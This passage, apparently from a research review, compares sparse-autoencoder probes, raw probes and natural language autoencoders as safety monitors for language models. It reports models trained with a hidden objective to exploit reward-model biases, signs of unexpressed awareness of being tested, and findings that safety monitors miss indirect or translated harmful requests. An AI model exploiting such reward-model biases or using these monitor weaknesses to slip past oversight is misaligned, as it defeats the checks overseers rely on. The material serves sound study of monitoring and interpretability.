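The SAE also helped the researchers find flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two datasets. The researchers removed such differences before comparing the probes. Without the SAE, the raw probe might have learned to treat questions as harmless, so the less readable detector may have succeeded partly because of the readable features.

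### Whether SAE probes add anything to ordinary classifiers

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the study of 113 classification tasks that Peng and colleagues cite. It tested whether someone who already has ordinary classifiers would gain by adding SAE probes. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, spam, toxic messages and ungrammatical sentences.

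For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token, along with SAE probes that used 16 or 128 features. They chose the method with the highest AUROC on validation examples and measured its AUROC on separate test examples. They did this once with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without.

An SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test result. This can happen because each extra candidate adds another chance of picking a method that did well on the validation examples only by luck. The researchers then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or mislabeling up to half of the examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average result under any of these conditions. They also worked better with more features,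 but using more features makes them harder to read.

A feature with a sensible label can still miss inputs that the label seems to cover. One SAE feature, which a language model described as responding to mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" in texts with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. A monitor that used a similar feature for weapons could miss requests in French, and a reviewer who read only the label would have no reason to suspect it.

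Reading the labels helped a little. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank the eight features in a probe by relevance, and kept only the most relevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the translated texts and by 0.052 on a test of whether a passage answers a question. Both gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change in data.

In one case, using a single feature was an advantage. A majority of three language models disagreed with the original label on about a quarter of 1,000 examples from a well-known grammar dataset. Among several classifiers trained on the original labels, a single SAE feature did best on the examples that seemed mislabelled, followed by a probe with 128 features and then an ordinary classifier. A detector with fewer adjustable parts has less capacity to learn mistakes in its training labels. Across all the examples, however, the classifiers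 were about equally accurate when judged against the corrected labels.

### Comparing detectors that read the same tokens

SAE probes do better when they use every token instead of only the last. Max-pooling is a simple way to do this. It takes each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary last-token classifiers on 2.2% of datasets without max-pooling and on 19.6% with it.

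But the ordinary classifiers were still reading one token. The researchers therefore added a probe that reads the raw activations of all tokens and learns how much weight to give each:

score = Σₜ aₜ(v·hₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

In this attention probe, hₜ is the activation at token t, the vector v measures the evidence at each token, and q determines the token's share aₜ of the total weight. When the comparison included attention probes, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won fell to 8.7%.

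Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels first described their early findings in a post titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* They later changed the title and called their results "substantially more negative", after finding that better baselines removed most of the SAE probes' advantage. Similar doubts apply to the favourable results from Gallifant and colleagues, who compared SAE features from many tokens with raw probes that used only one.

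They also apply to *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, in which Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing of OpenAI recommend SAE probes for some uses. Tillman and Mossing tested monitors on an earlier version of GPT-4o, using an SAE with about 512,000 features. The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts, to tell correct answers to obscure factual questions from wrong ones, and to recognise the sentiment of film reviews. They compared four main methods.

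| Method | What produces the score | Extra computation for each item |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | The difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" | The model reads the passage again, followed by a question |
| Raw probe | The activation at the last token | Almost none |
| SAE probe | The highest strengths of 1,000 selected features across the passage | The SAE runs on every token |
| Prompted probe | The last activation after a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" | The model reads the passage again, followed by the question |

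With enough labelled examples, all three kinds of probe could beat asking the model directly. The prompted probe needed the fewest examples. With many examples, the SAE probe performed about as well as the prompted probe and beat the raw probe on most tasks. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend SAE probes when an operator has plenty of labelled data and it is practical to train an SAE but not to run the model on every passage twice.

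The SAE probe used the whole passage, while the raw probe used only one token. Max-pooling the raw activations made the raw probe worse, probably because a high value on a single raw coordinate has no particular meaning. The paper reports no results for an attention probe, so some of the SAE's advantage may have come from using more of the passage.

A reviewer could not follow a detector that uses 1,000 features, but for harassment, ten features were enough for competitive results when the researchers used all their training data. This is encouraging for readable detectors of familiar kinds of abuse, but the test set contained only 149 harassing passages.

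Tillman and Mossing also tested how well the probes worked when the data changed between English and other languages, or between conversations and single passages. For the same performance on familiar data, the SAE probe did worse than the raw probe in two of four comparisons, while the prompted probe did at least as well as the raw probe in all four. None of these probes was clearly the best detector available. Tillman and Mossing report anecdotal evidence that a much smaller model, fine-tuned on a larger moderation dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods at detecting harassment and violence.

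### Goodfire's detector for personal data

The strongest result in favour of SAE features comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the researchers trained the detector only on messages written by language models, but it had to work on real messages in English and Japanese.

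Llama 3.1 8B ran alongside Rakuten's main model, and classifiers were trained to label each token, some using raw activations and others using features from an SAE with 32,768 features. The comparison also included attention probes, so it avoids the main weakness of Tillman and Mossing's comparison.

On real messages, the SAE probe had higher recall than the raw probes and the attention probes, and it lost less accuracy when moved from synthetic to real data. Rakuten deployed it. The detector ran on Llama 3.1 8B, the same model for which Rahman found an AUROC of 0.477, so Rahman's result cannot mean that the model's SAE features are useless in general.

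When Llama 3.1 8B was used as a judge, prompted to find the personal data and write its answer, its F1 score was 51%. The SAE probe on the same model reached 96%. Only stronger judges, such as GPT-5 Mini or Claude Opus 4.1, matched the probe, and they cost between 10 and 500 times as much.

But one opaque detector, a small language model called DeBERTa that the researchers fine-tuned for the task, found as many items with exactly the right boundaries as the SAE probe did. It did better than the probe when finding at least half of an item was enough. Goodfire prefers probes partly because engineers can add new ones without retraining a model or affecting the existing detectors.

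The SAE probe was also less readable than its inputs because its classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is harder for a reviewer to follow than a rule with five gates. Goodfire says the features were very interpretable, but it did not publish its analysis of them and has a commercial interest in such methods succeeding. The experiment shows that SAE features can support an accurate detector, but it did not test how accurate a detector simple enough to read would be.

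Goodfire was surprised by the result and suggests several possible reasons. The change from synthetic to real data may have been larger than the changes in other studies. The SAE had eight features per activation coordinate, compared with about 32 in most earlier work, and a smaller SAE may be less likely to split one concept across many features. The detector also judged individual tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was in Japanese. In a separate test on data like the training set, SAE probes beat raw probes in Japanese and in mixed text but not in English alone.

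### What determines the size of the gap

The accuracy lost depends heavily on the type of data. In tables whose columns already have meanings, a designer can often write a readable rule without losing much. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) studied models for public policy in *It's Just Not That Simple* and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Rudin also denies that such a trade-off is necessary. But Bell and colleagues found that interpretable models were not more explainable than other models, so a designer who chooses a simple model to get better explanations won't necessarily get them.

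A readable monitor for a language model is likely to lose less accuracy when a few tokens show the harm clearly, as with a phone number, because one or two features may be enough to detect it. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses SAE features to detect violence, sexual content, privacy violations and criminal planning as a model writes. In the examples inspected in the paper, the chosen features responded to the relevant words, while detectors trained on labels for individual tokens raised too many alarms. These examples show that SAE features can locate some harms well, but there are too few of them to establish which detector is more accurate overall.

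Harmful intent is harder to locate. Smith and colleagues suggest that it may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and that what counts as harmful may depend on the judgement of the people who labelled the data. If so, even a perfect SAE might have no small set of features that captures it. They also suggest that the SAE may have missed or distorted the relevant concepts. It is hard to tell these explanations apart because there is no list of a real language model's true concepts to check against.

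*SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem with artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes trained on these activations had a mean F1 score of 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The SAE was less accurate even though every concept in the test was a real feature of the data, so better SAEs could close some of the gap. Progress on real models has been slow, however. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that the newer ones did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

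Even the same SAE design can behave differently on another model. In the training formula above, making all activations 34 times larger multiplies the squared error by 1,156 but the penalty on feature strengths by only 34, so training puts much less emphasis on keeping the number of active features low. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* reports a scale difference of about this size for GPT-oss, which required a higher λ. The result of comparing an SAE probe with a raw probe therefore depends partly on how well the SAE was trained.

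The gap between SAE probes and raw probes usually widens when the data changes. SAE probes lost more accuracy than raw probes on Smith and colleagues' new jailbreaks, on Kantamneni and colleagues' altered tasks, and in two of Tillman and Mossing's four comparisons. Goodfire found the opposite, so an operator can't assume the gap will widen without testing on real traffic. A wider gap is especially concerning for safety monitors because attackers deliberately change their prompts and can easily evade a detector that loses accuracy on unfamiliar wording.

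The gap also depends on whether the harm was known in advance. The raw probes in these studies learned from labelled examples, which nobody can collect for an unforeseen harm. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* trains its SAEs on about 206,000 activations from safe text for each model and uses the same data for anomaly-detection methods. Supervised probes are not a fair standard for such an SAE, which should be compared with other methods that need no examples of harm.

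SAEs can also do well at tasks other than detection. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* tested a defence that steers a model with SAE features, using four models and 13 jailbreaks. The defence balanced safety and usefulness about as well as, or better than, defences that use raw activations. But *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* found that the features that made this defence work were mostly tied to token positions, so they would tell a reviewer little about a prompt's content.

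## Whether feature explanations give the detector's reasons

SAE features usually detect harm less accurately than raw activations, so a designer may flag inputs with a probe on the raw activations and use the features only to explain the flags. The explanation is then faithful only if the features it lists are the ones that moved the probe's score. InterpGuard lists the strongest features in a flagged prompt, but a strong feature can add almost nothing to the score or even lower it.

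### The exact split of a linear probe's score

Replacing h in a linear probe's formula with the SAE's description of it, Σ fᵢdᵢ + b + error, and multiplying out the brackets gives:

w·h + c = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b + w·error + c

Each feature contributes its strength fᵢ times its weight w·dᵢ to the score, while w·b and c are the same for every prompt. The split is exact even for a poor SAE because the error term includes whatever the features miss, though a poor SAE leaves more of the score unlabeled.

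Suppose that three features are active in a prompt and that w·b + c = 0.

| Part of the activation | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chemistry" | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "Asks for instructions" | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| "Fiction" | 5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Error | – | – | 1.4 |
| Score | | | 3.0 |

The strongest feature, "chemistry", adds only 0.8 to the score. The second strongest, "fiction", lowers it. A monitor that showed only these two would omit the feature that raised the score most, and a reviewer might conclude that the probe flagged the prompt because it was a story about chemistry.

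The error term adds 1.4, or 47% of the score, which comes from something the SAE did not capture. Whether that matters depends on the threshold τ. If τ is 2, the labelled features would not have raised the flag on their own, because they add up to only 1.6. Removing "asks for instructions" would also bring the score below the threshold, to 1.2. Removing "chemistry" would leave it at 2.2, so the flag would stand.

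*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits the scores that a model's activations give to possible next words. It counts a split as adequate if the labelled part has the same sign as the full score and differs from it by less than 50%. The example passes with a difference of 47%. A monitor needs a stricter test, in which the labelled part and the full score must fall on the same side of the threshold τ.

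Reviewers may also want to know why the monitor flagged this prompt but passed a similar one. Suppose a student's question about the history of the same chemical has a "chemistry" strength of 8, no other active features, an error term of 0.3 and a score of 1.1. Subtracting the question's split from the flagged prompt's divides the difference of 1.9 into 1.8 from the request for instructions, −1.0 from the fiction, 1.1 from the error and nothing from the chemistry. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar subtraction to a linear classifier, comparing original inputs with altered versions. It then restores selected features to their original values and checks whether this corrects the classifier's mistake. The restoration changes only the classifier's arithmetic, so it tests the detector's reasons and does not affect the language model's behaviour.

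### Why strength and weight both mislead

If ranking features by strength is a mistake, one possible remedy is to rank them by weight. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe that separates true statements from false ones. The probe reads the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when a prompt has told the model to answer deceptively, and it has an AUROC of 0.98.

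The researchers made two lists of 16 SAE features. They chose the first by the size of each feature's weight, w·dᵢ. They chose the second by training a filter to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible, which accounts for how strongly each feature activates as well as its weight. Only three features appeared on both lists. Removing the features with the largest weights changed the probe's score by 16%, while removing the ones the filter selected changed it by 40%. A feature with a large weight contributes nothing when it is inactive, and a list of weights doesn't show how often that happens.

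Tiwari and colleagues also found that the features a probe relies on can depend on how an engineer trains it. They varied the penalty that training places on large weights in a second probe for the same task. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 most heavily weighted features with the strongest penalty and the 30 with no penalty had an overlap of 0.07, or about four shared features.

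If an operator retrained a probe with a different penalty, the new probe could flag almost the same inputs for different reasons. Each explanation might be faithful to its own probe. A reviewer would be wrong to read either one as a fact about the prompt alone, since it also depends on which of several suitable probes the operator used.

### Where the split stops being exact

Averaging a linear probe's score over a prompt's tokens keeps the split exact, with each feature's average strength in place of fᵢ. Mapping the score to the range from 0 to 1 makes the split inexact. Under the usual mapping, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), the example's score of 3.0 becomes 0.95. Removing "chemistry" lowers it by 0.05 and removing "asks for instructions" lowers it by 0.18, but removing both lowers it by 0.35, more than the sum of the two separate drops. An engineer can avoid the problem by splitting the score before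 mapping it.

This method doesn't fully work for other detectors. In an attention probe, each token's share of the total weight depends on the activations, so a feature can raise the score by drawing weight towards a token that looks harmful. Splitting the score among features is exact only if the engineer holds the shares fixed, which leaves out this effect. Goodfire's random forest has no weights w to multiply, so the method doesn't apply to it.

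Some decisions cannot be correctly split into a separate contribution from each concept. *GateWatch* points out that a classifier that adds up such contributions cannot express a rule that flags a prompt when exactly one of two concepts is present. Under this rule, concept A raises the score when B is absent and lowers it when B is present, so any single number for A's contribution will be wrong for some prompts.

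If the detector is a language model, many layers of computation come between a feature and the verdict. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) explains that later computation can make features reinforce or suppress one another, so their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. It measures this by removing different subsets of the features and keeping the rest of the activation fixed. Even ten features have 1,024 subsets, too many for most operators to test for every flag.

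A method that needs less compute estimates a feature's contribution by multiplying the feature's strength by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as that strength changes. For a linear probe, the gradient is w·dᵢ and the estimate is exact.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether gradients predict how single features affect a language model's answer. Using four combinations of model and sparse autoencoder, they switched off one feature at a time and recorded whether the answer became more or less likely. When there was an effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases. A probe fitted to each feature's activity across many prompts was right in only 17% to 35%. Some of the probe's errors occurred because it used only the last token, and so predicted no effect for features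 active only on earlier tokens.

In one example, a model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but they also prove that no statistic computed from ordinary prompts alone can determine what a feature does. Those prompts show only how a model responds to the activations they produce, and two models could agree on every such prompt yet respond differently when someone changes a single feature.

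### An audit of explanations for insider-threat flags

Workplace security offers a detailed case of what can go wrong when a detector's score has no exact split. An insider threat is a worker who misuses legitimate access, for example by copying confidential files before leaving. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-8B, on written records of ordinary workers' days. The detector's score for a new day is the model's average surprise at the text:

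score = average over tokens of −log P(token given the earlier tokens)

Days that the model predicts badly get high scores, and an organisation would pass the highest-scoring days to an analyst. The records come from CERT, a set of simulated workplace logs with scripted incidents.

Each record contains the day's activity and a profile of the worker, including their place in the organisation and personality traits. Angdembay scored the same predictions in three ways. The ordinary AUROC compares incident days with normal days from all workers. The within-user AUROC compares each insider's incident days only with that person's normal days.

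| Part of the record that counts towards the score | Ordinary AUROC | Within-user AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

Counting only behaviour raised the within-user AUROC from 0.684 to 0.851 and improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders. The full score had therefore partly ranked people instead of days. An ordinary AUROC can fail to show this, because 99.53% of the pairs it compares in this dataset come from different people.

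The profile still mattered even when it no longer counted towards the score. When Angdembay replaced a worker's profile with someone else's and left the activity unchanged, the fine-tuned model scored the activity as more surprising, but the same model before fine-tuning did not. Some of this effect may be legitimate, since downloading a database is more normal for some jobs than for others. But an analyst receiving a flag would want to know that it depended on who the worker was.

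To explain the scores, Angdembay trained an SAE on the differences that fine-tuning had made to the model's activations. The explanation listed the five features that were most active on the incident days of 35 insiders, relative to a comparison group without insiders. A single person accounted for 83% of one feature's activity among those insiders. In a second CERT dataset, which has only five insiders, changing the comparison group replaced much of the list. The features originally chosen there were active on only 14 of 73 incident days that were not used to select them, and all 14 came from two people. A list like this could easily present the habits of one or two workers as insider behaviour.

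Angdembay then removed the five features inside the model and measured the effect on insiders whose data had not been used to choose them. Their anomaly scores on incident days rose slightly, so the model did use the features. However, the effect was no larger on incident days than on matched normal days, and it was smaller on incident days when measured against the effect of removing five other active features. The rise also means that, on average, the features had been making incident days look more ordinary, which is awkward for the explanation.

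### The tipping radius

A removal test needs a control, because any edit to an activation may disturb the model. Angdembay's main control is an edit that leaves the named features intact but is otherwise as similar to the removal as possible. The features' measured effect, θ, is the change in the score after the removal minus the change after the control.

Which control is "most similar" depends on how much weight each neuron's change gets. One standard rule weights every neuron equally, and another measures each change relative to the neuron's typical size. Both rules are reasonable, but they select different controls for the same removal and so give different values of θ.

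The tipping radius is the smallest adjustment to the rule that should bring θ down to zero, according to a linear approximation:

r* = 2|θ| / Σ|cⱼ|

Here cⱼ is the rate at which θ changes as neuron j is given more weight. Suppose θ is 3 and each of 900 neurons has a rate of 0.1 or −0.1, so the absolute values add up to 90. The tipping radius is then 6/90, or about 0.067. An adjustment of that size changes the relative importance of any two neurons by at most 7%, but it can erase the whole effect if someone picks each neuron's direction for that purpose. If the directions were random, most of the 900 shifts would cancel, and θ would typically change by about 3%.

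Angdembay reports the radius as a share of the distance between the two standard rules. The radius was at most 18% of that distance in 33 of 34 runs across seven language models. Rerunning the models with the adjusted rule removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. Random adjustments of the same size usually left the effect largely intact, so an ordinary robustness check would have missed the weakness.

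The finding is a warning about what a motivated analyst could do, and it doesn't show that honest tests usually go wrong. In most runs, switching completely from one standard rule to the other kept the sign of the effect and changed its size by 1% to 46%. Most of the runs used general-purpose models, and on the fine-tuned detectors the effects were often too small to measure well. Angdembay recommends fixing the rule before anyone sees the results and publishing the tipping radius with them. That would make it hard for a company to search for a test that its preferred explanation passes.

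### When the label names the wrong property

A feature can contribute to the detector's score and still have a misleading label. A language model usually writes the label from texts on which the feature is strongly active, and researchers then check how well the label predicts the feature's activity on new texts (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

This procedure has trouble separating properties that nearly always occur together. If most of the harmful texts in a dataset are also blunt, a feature for bluntness could receive a label about harm and still score well in the check. The *DECODE* system uses agreement among several explainers as a sign that a label is reliable, but explainers that read the same texts could all make the same mistake.

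To separate harm from bluntness, Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Language models and human annotators checked that the three versions had the same intent. Karne set every monitor to flag 1% of a pool of harmless prompts. The table shows, for four of the monitors, the share of harmful requests each one flagged.

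| Monitor | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |
| Linear probe on the protected model | 43% | 79% | 94% |

The protected model, Gemma-4-31B, answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. The monitors were therefore weakest on the wording most likely to get an answer. Even gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy, missed 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt form but answered in a softer version.

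To test whether bluntness itself affected Qwen3Guard's verdicts, Karne computed the average difference between the guard's activations on blunt and indirect requests. Adding this difference while the guard read indirect requests raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%, with no change to the text. A difference computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. The experiment covers only one guard, and Karne notes that the edit may have carried some information about harm. But harmful content in the source requests can't explain the 96% result, because those requests were all harmless.

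Karne did not test SAE labels, but a reviewer who saw the label "harmful request" beside one of these flags would find it convincing. The request would be harmful, but the reviewer would not learn from the label that a politer version might have passed.

Knowing the real reason also made a repair possible. An engineer who believed the label about harm would have had no reason to vary the wording of the training prompts. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, which raised its recall from 24% to 98% on new indirect requests that the model answers. But the guard then began to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm and flagged 16% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data reduced that to 1.1%, with recall at 89%.

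A feature that tracks position can similarly be mistaken for one that tracks meaning. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* found that 21 of 25 jailbreak-defence features were positional. The method that selected the 25 features compared harmful requests on their own with the same requests inside a jailbreak, and kept the features whose activity differed most. The 21 features are active almost only on the first token of a prompt. A jailbreak puts other text before the request, so these features are inactive on the request whatever it is about.

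The researchers detected this by measuring how much each token influences a feature. They turn the influences into shares pₜ that add up to 1 and calculate:

nonlocality = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature scores 0 if it depends on one token and 4 if it depends equally on 16. The 21 positional features all scored 0, which is hard to reconcile with any label about harmful intent.

Successful steering would not have revealed the mistake of thinking that the positional features recognise jailbreaks. Steering the model along these features raised the share of attacks it resisted from 51% to 91%, but steering along two random directions also raised it, to 63% and 78%.

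### Detecting a property without controlling it

Researchers often test a probe's direction by changing it inside the monitored model and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Such changes frequently do little, even when the probe detects well. In *Lagged Coupling* (2026), probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from an early point in the models' training, but steering along their directions had no effect in 43 of 48 tests and was harmful in four. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how errors spread through a model's written reasoning, used probes to predict the model's type of behaviour. Steering along a single probe direction changed the type no more than steering along random directions.

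Weak probes may account for some of these failures. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions that predict when a model will give in and flip its answer. Removing directions with probe quality scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, while removing one that scored 0.778 cut the flip rate by 4.8 percentage points. Even the direction that scored 0.632 predicted flips better than chance. Three models are too few to set a general threshold.

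The features that best explain a detector's score can differ from those that most influence the model's answers. In an experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the 16 features with the largest probe weights moved the probe's score by 16% and changed 6% of the model's answers. Removing another 16 features, which ranked highly both for the probe and for the model's own sensitivity, moved the score by only 5% but changed 12% of the answers. An engineer would therefore prefer the first set for explaining the probe's flags and the second for changing the model.

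Most flags on users' requests can be sound even if the features behind them do not causally control the model's behaviour. A probe can correctly detect that a user wants help with a bomb from information that the model never uses in its reply. Causal control matters when the explanation makes a claim about the monitored model, such as that it was about to deceive the user. Evidence that the probe detects deceptive answers does not show that the labelled features caused those answers.

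Relying on information the model doesn't use is also risky in practice, because further training could change or erase that information without affecting the model's behaviour. The probe would then lose its signal while the danger remained. An operator would need to retest the probe after each model update.

### Older disagreements between attribution methods

The problem of choosing among explanations is older than SAEs. LIME, introduced in 2016, explains a decision by deleting parts of the input in many combinations and fitting a simple linear model to the resulting scores. SHAP, introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory that gives each part its average effect on the score across every order in which the parts could be added.

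These methods can disagree even about a simple detector. Suppose a detector gives a prompt a score of 1 if it contains a weapon's name or a request for instructions, and 0 otherwise. If a prompt contains both, deleting either one leaves the score at 1, so a test that deletes one part at a time gives each a contribution of 0. SHAP, starting from an empty prompt, gives each part 0.5, because whichever is added first raises the score by 1, the other adds nothing, and SHAP averages over both orders. LIME also gives each part 0.5 if it weights all versions of the prompt equally, but the value falls towards 0 as it puts more weight on versions close to the original.

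These numbers are all calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Deleting one part of the input shows whether the detector would still flag it without that part. SHAP divides the credit for the flag among the parts, and the division depends on the starting point, just as Angdembay's list of features depended on the comparison group. Users who are given the numbers without being told what they measure may delete the weapon's name and expect the flag to disappear.

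### Tests for a feature explanation

An engineer can check the feature labels before deployment, but has to check how the score is split among the features for each flag. The following tests would catch most of the errors described above.

1. *The named features are enough to raise the flag.* The engineer adds up their contributions, together with the constant terms, and leaves out the error. If the total falls below τ, the monitor should tell the reader that the labels don't account for the flag.
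2. *Editing the text has the predicted effect.* For a linear probe, removing a feature from the formula only repeats the arithmetic of the split. Rewriting the prompt is more informative. If "asks for instructions" contributes 1.8 and the score falls by 0.2 when the request for instructions is gone, the label is probably wrong or other features have taken over.
3. *The explanation distinguishes flagged items from similar harmless ones.* InterpGuard's figure of 98% would need a matching figure for mistaken flags. The comparison group should include different people as well as different prompts.
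4. *The feature follows the meaning in its label.* It should stay active when someone paraphrases, translates or moves the relevant passage, and stay inactive when its trigger words appear in an unrelated text.
5. *Other reasonable choices give a similar answer.* The engineer retrains the probe with another penalty and repeats any removal test with another control, having chosen both before seeing the results. A list that changes completely may still be faithful to the deployed probe, but it is a poor basis for a statement about the user.

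Some detectors may have no feature explanation that passes. Wiryadi (2026) looked for SAE features that were more common in the errors of the high-stakes probes designed by McKenzie and colleagues than in the probes' correct predictions. On Llama 3.1 8B, a few features loosely related to finance and technical infrastructure were 10% to 15% more common in the errors. On Gemma 3 12B, the SAE gave no useful signal. An operator who has no passing explanation can still show a reviewer the flagged passage and the relevant rule, without feature labels.

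## Whether text written from activations can justify a flag

An SAE describes an activation with labels from a fixed dictionary, and a reviewer has to work out how the labels fit together. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes a few short passages about the activation. For a flagged prompt, it could write that the user wants bomb-making instructions and is using a story as cover, even if no SAE feature has that meaning. Although this text looks much more like a reason than a list of features does, it can justify the flag only if it is true and includes the information that led the detector to raise the flag.

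### How an NLA works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two modified copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a request to describe a vector, with the activation h inserted where the model would normally read a word. It then writes a description z. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z and estimates the original activation. Training makes the average squared error of this estimate, R(z), as small as possible:

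loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error.

The researchers report their results as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from always returning h̄.

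The loss does not require z to be readable or true. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. So they first trained both copies on summaries. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbaliser learned to write this summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activation from the summary. After this stage alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Later training penalises the verbaliser for moving far from this style of writing.

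An NLA therefore begins by imitating what another model would plausibly write about a text. In this it resembles the text generator that Jacovi and Goldberg describe in their warning about plausible explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, and they rely on the reconstruction stage to tie the text to the activation.

Activation oracles, a related method, answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model is aware that someone is testing it. Developers train oracles on activations for which they already know the answer, for example because an earlier instruction determined how the model would behave. An oracle suits a reviewer with a specific question, but the question hints at what a plausible answer would be. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6, simple rewordings of a question shifted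 the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about making brand names memorable. An NLA receives no question that could hint at an answer, but its text may leave out what the reviewer wants to know.

### What NLAs have helped researchers find

The strongest evidence for NLAs comes from investigations of models, such as the one that traced Claude's replies in the wrong language to faulty training data. In five conversations with such replies, the NLA text referred to the language of the coming reply long before the model wrote in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In one conversation, references to Russian appeared before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts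 translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they then found such examples.

NLAs also helped an auditing agent find a hidden objective. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it was trained on documents about an invented research paper claiming that reward models prefer this. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the common cause of these habits. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The result depended on the layer, since text from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

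A third use was to look for a model's unexpressed awareness of being tested. The researchers had the NLA describe activations at 50 random tokens in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a response as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, 26% on a well-known coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from awareness.

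*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that these results track a real difference between tests and ordinary use, but questions whether the difference is a belief. An activation that represented only artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes in the same way. The rates also depend on the counting rule, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare conditions.

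The clearest evidence that NLAs can reveal something absent from the text comes from twelve models in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. On identical text containing none of the three words, NLAs named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%, a difference that only the activations could have caused.

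In most of these cases, researchers could check the NLA's suggestion against something else, such as the training data or a word they had chosen themselves. A reviewer who receives one flag and one description usually has no such check.

### False claims about the input

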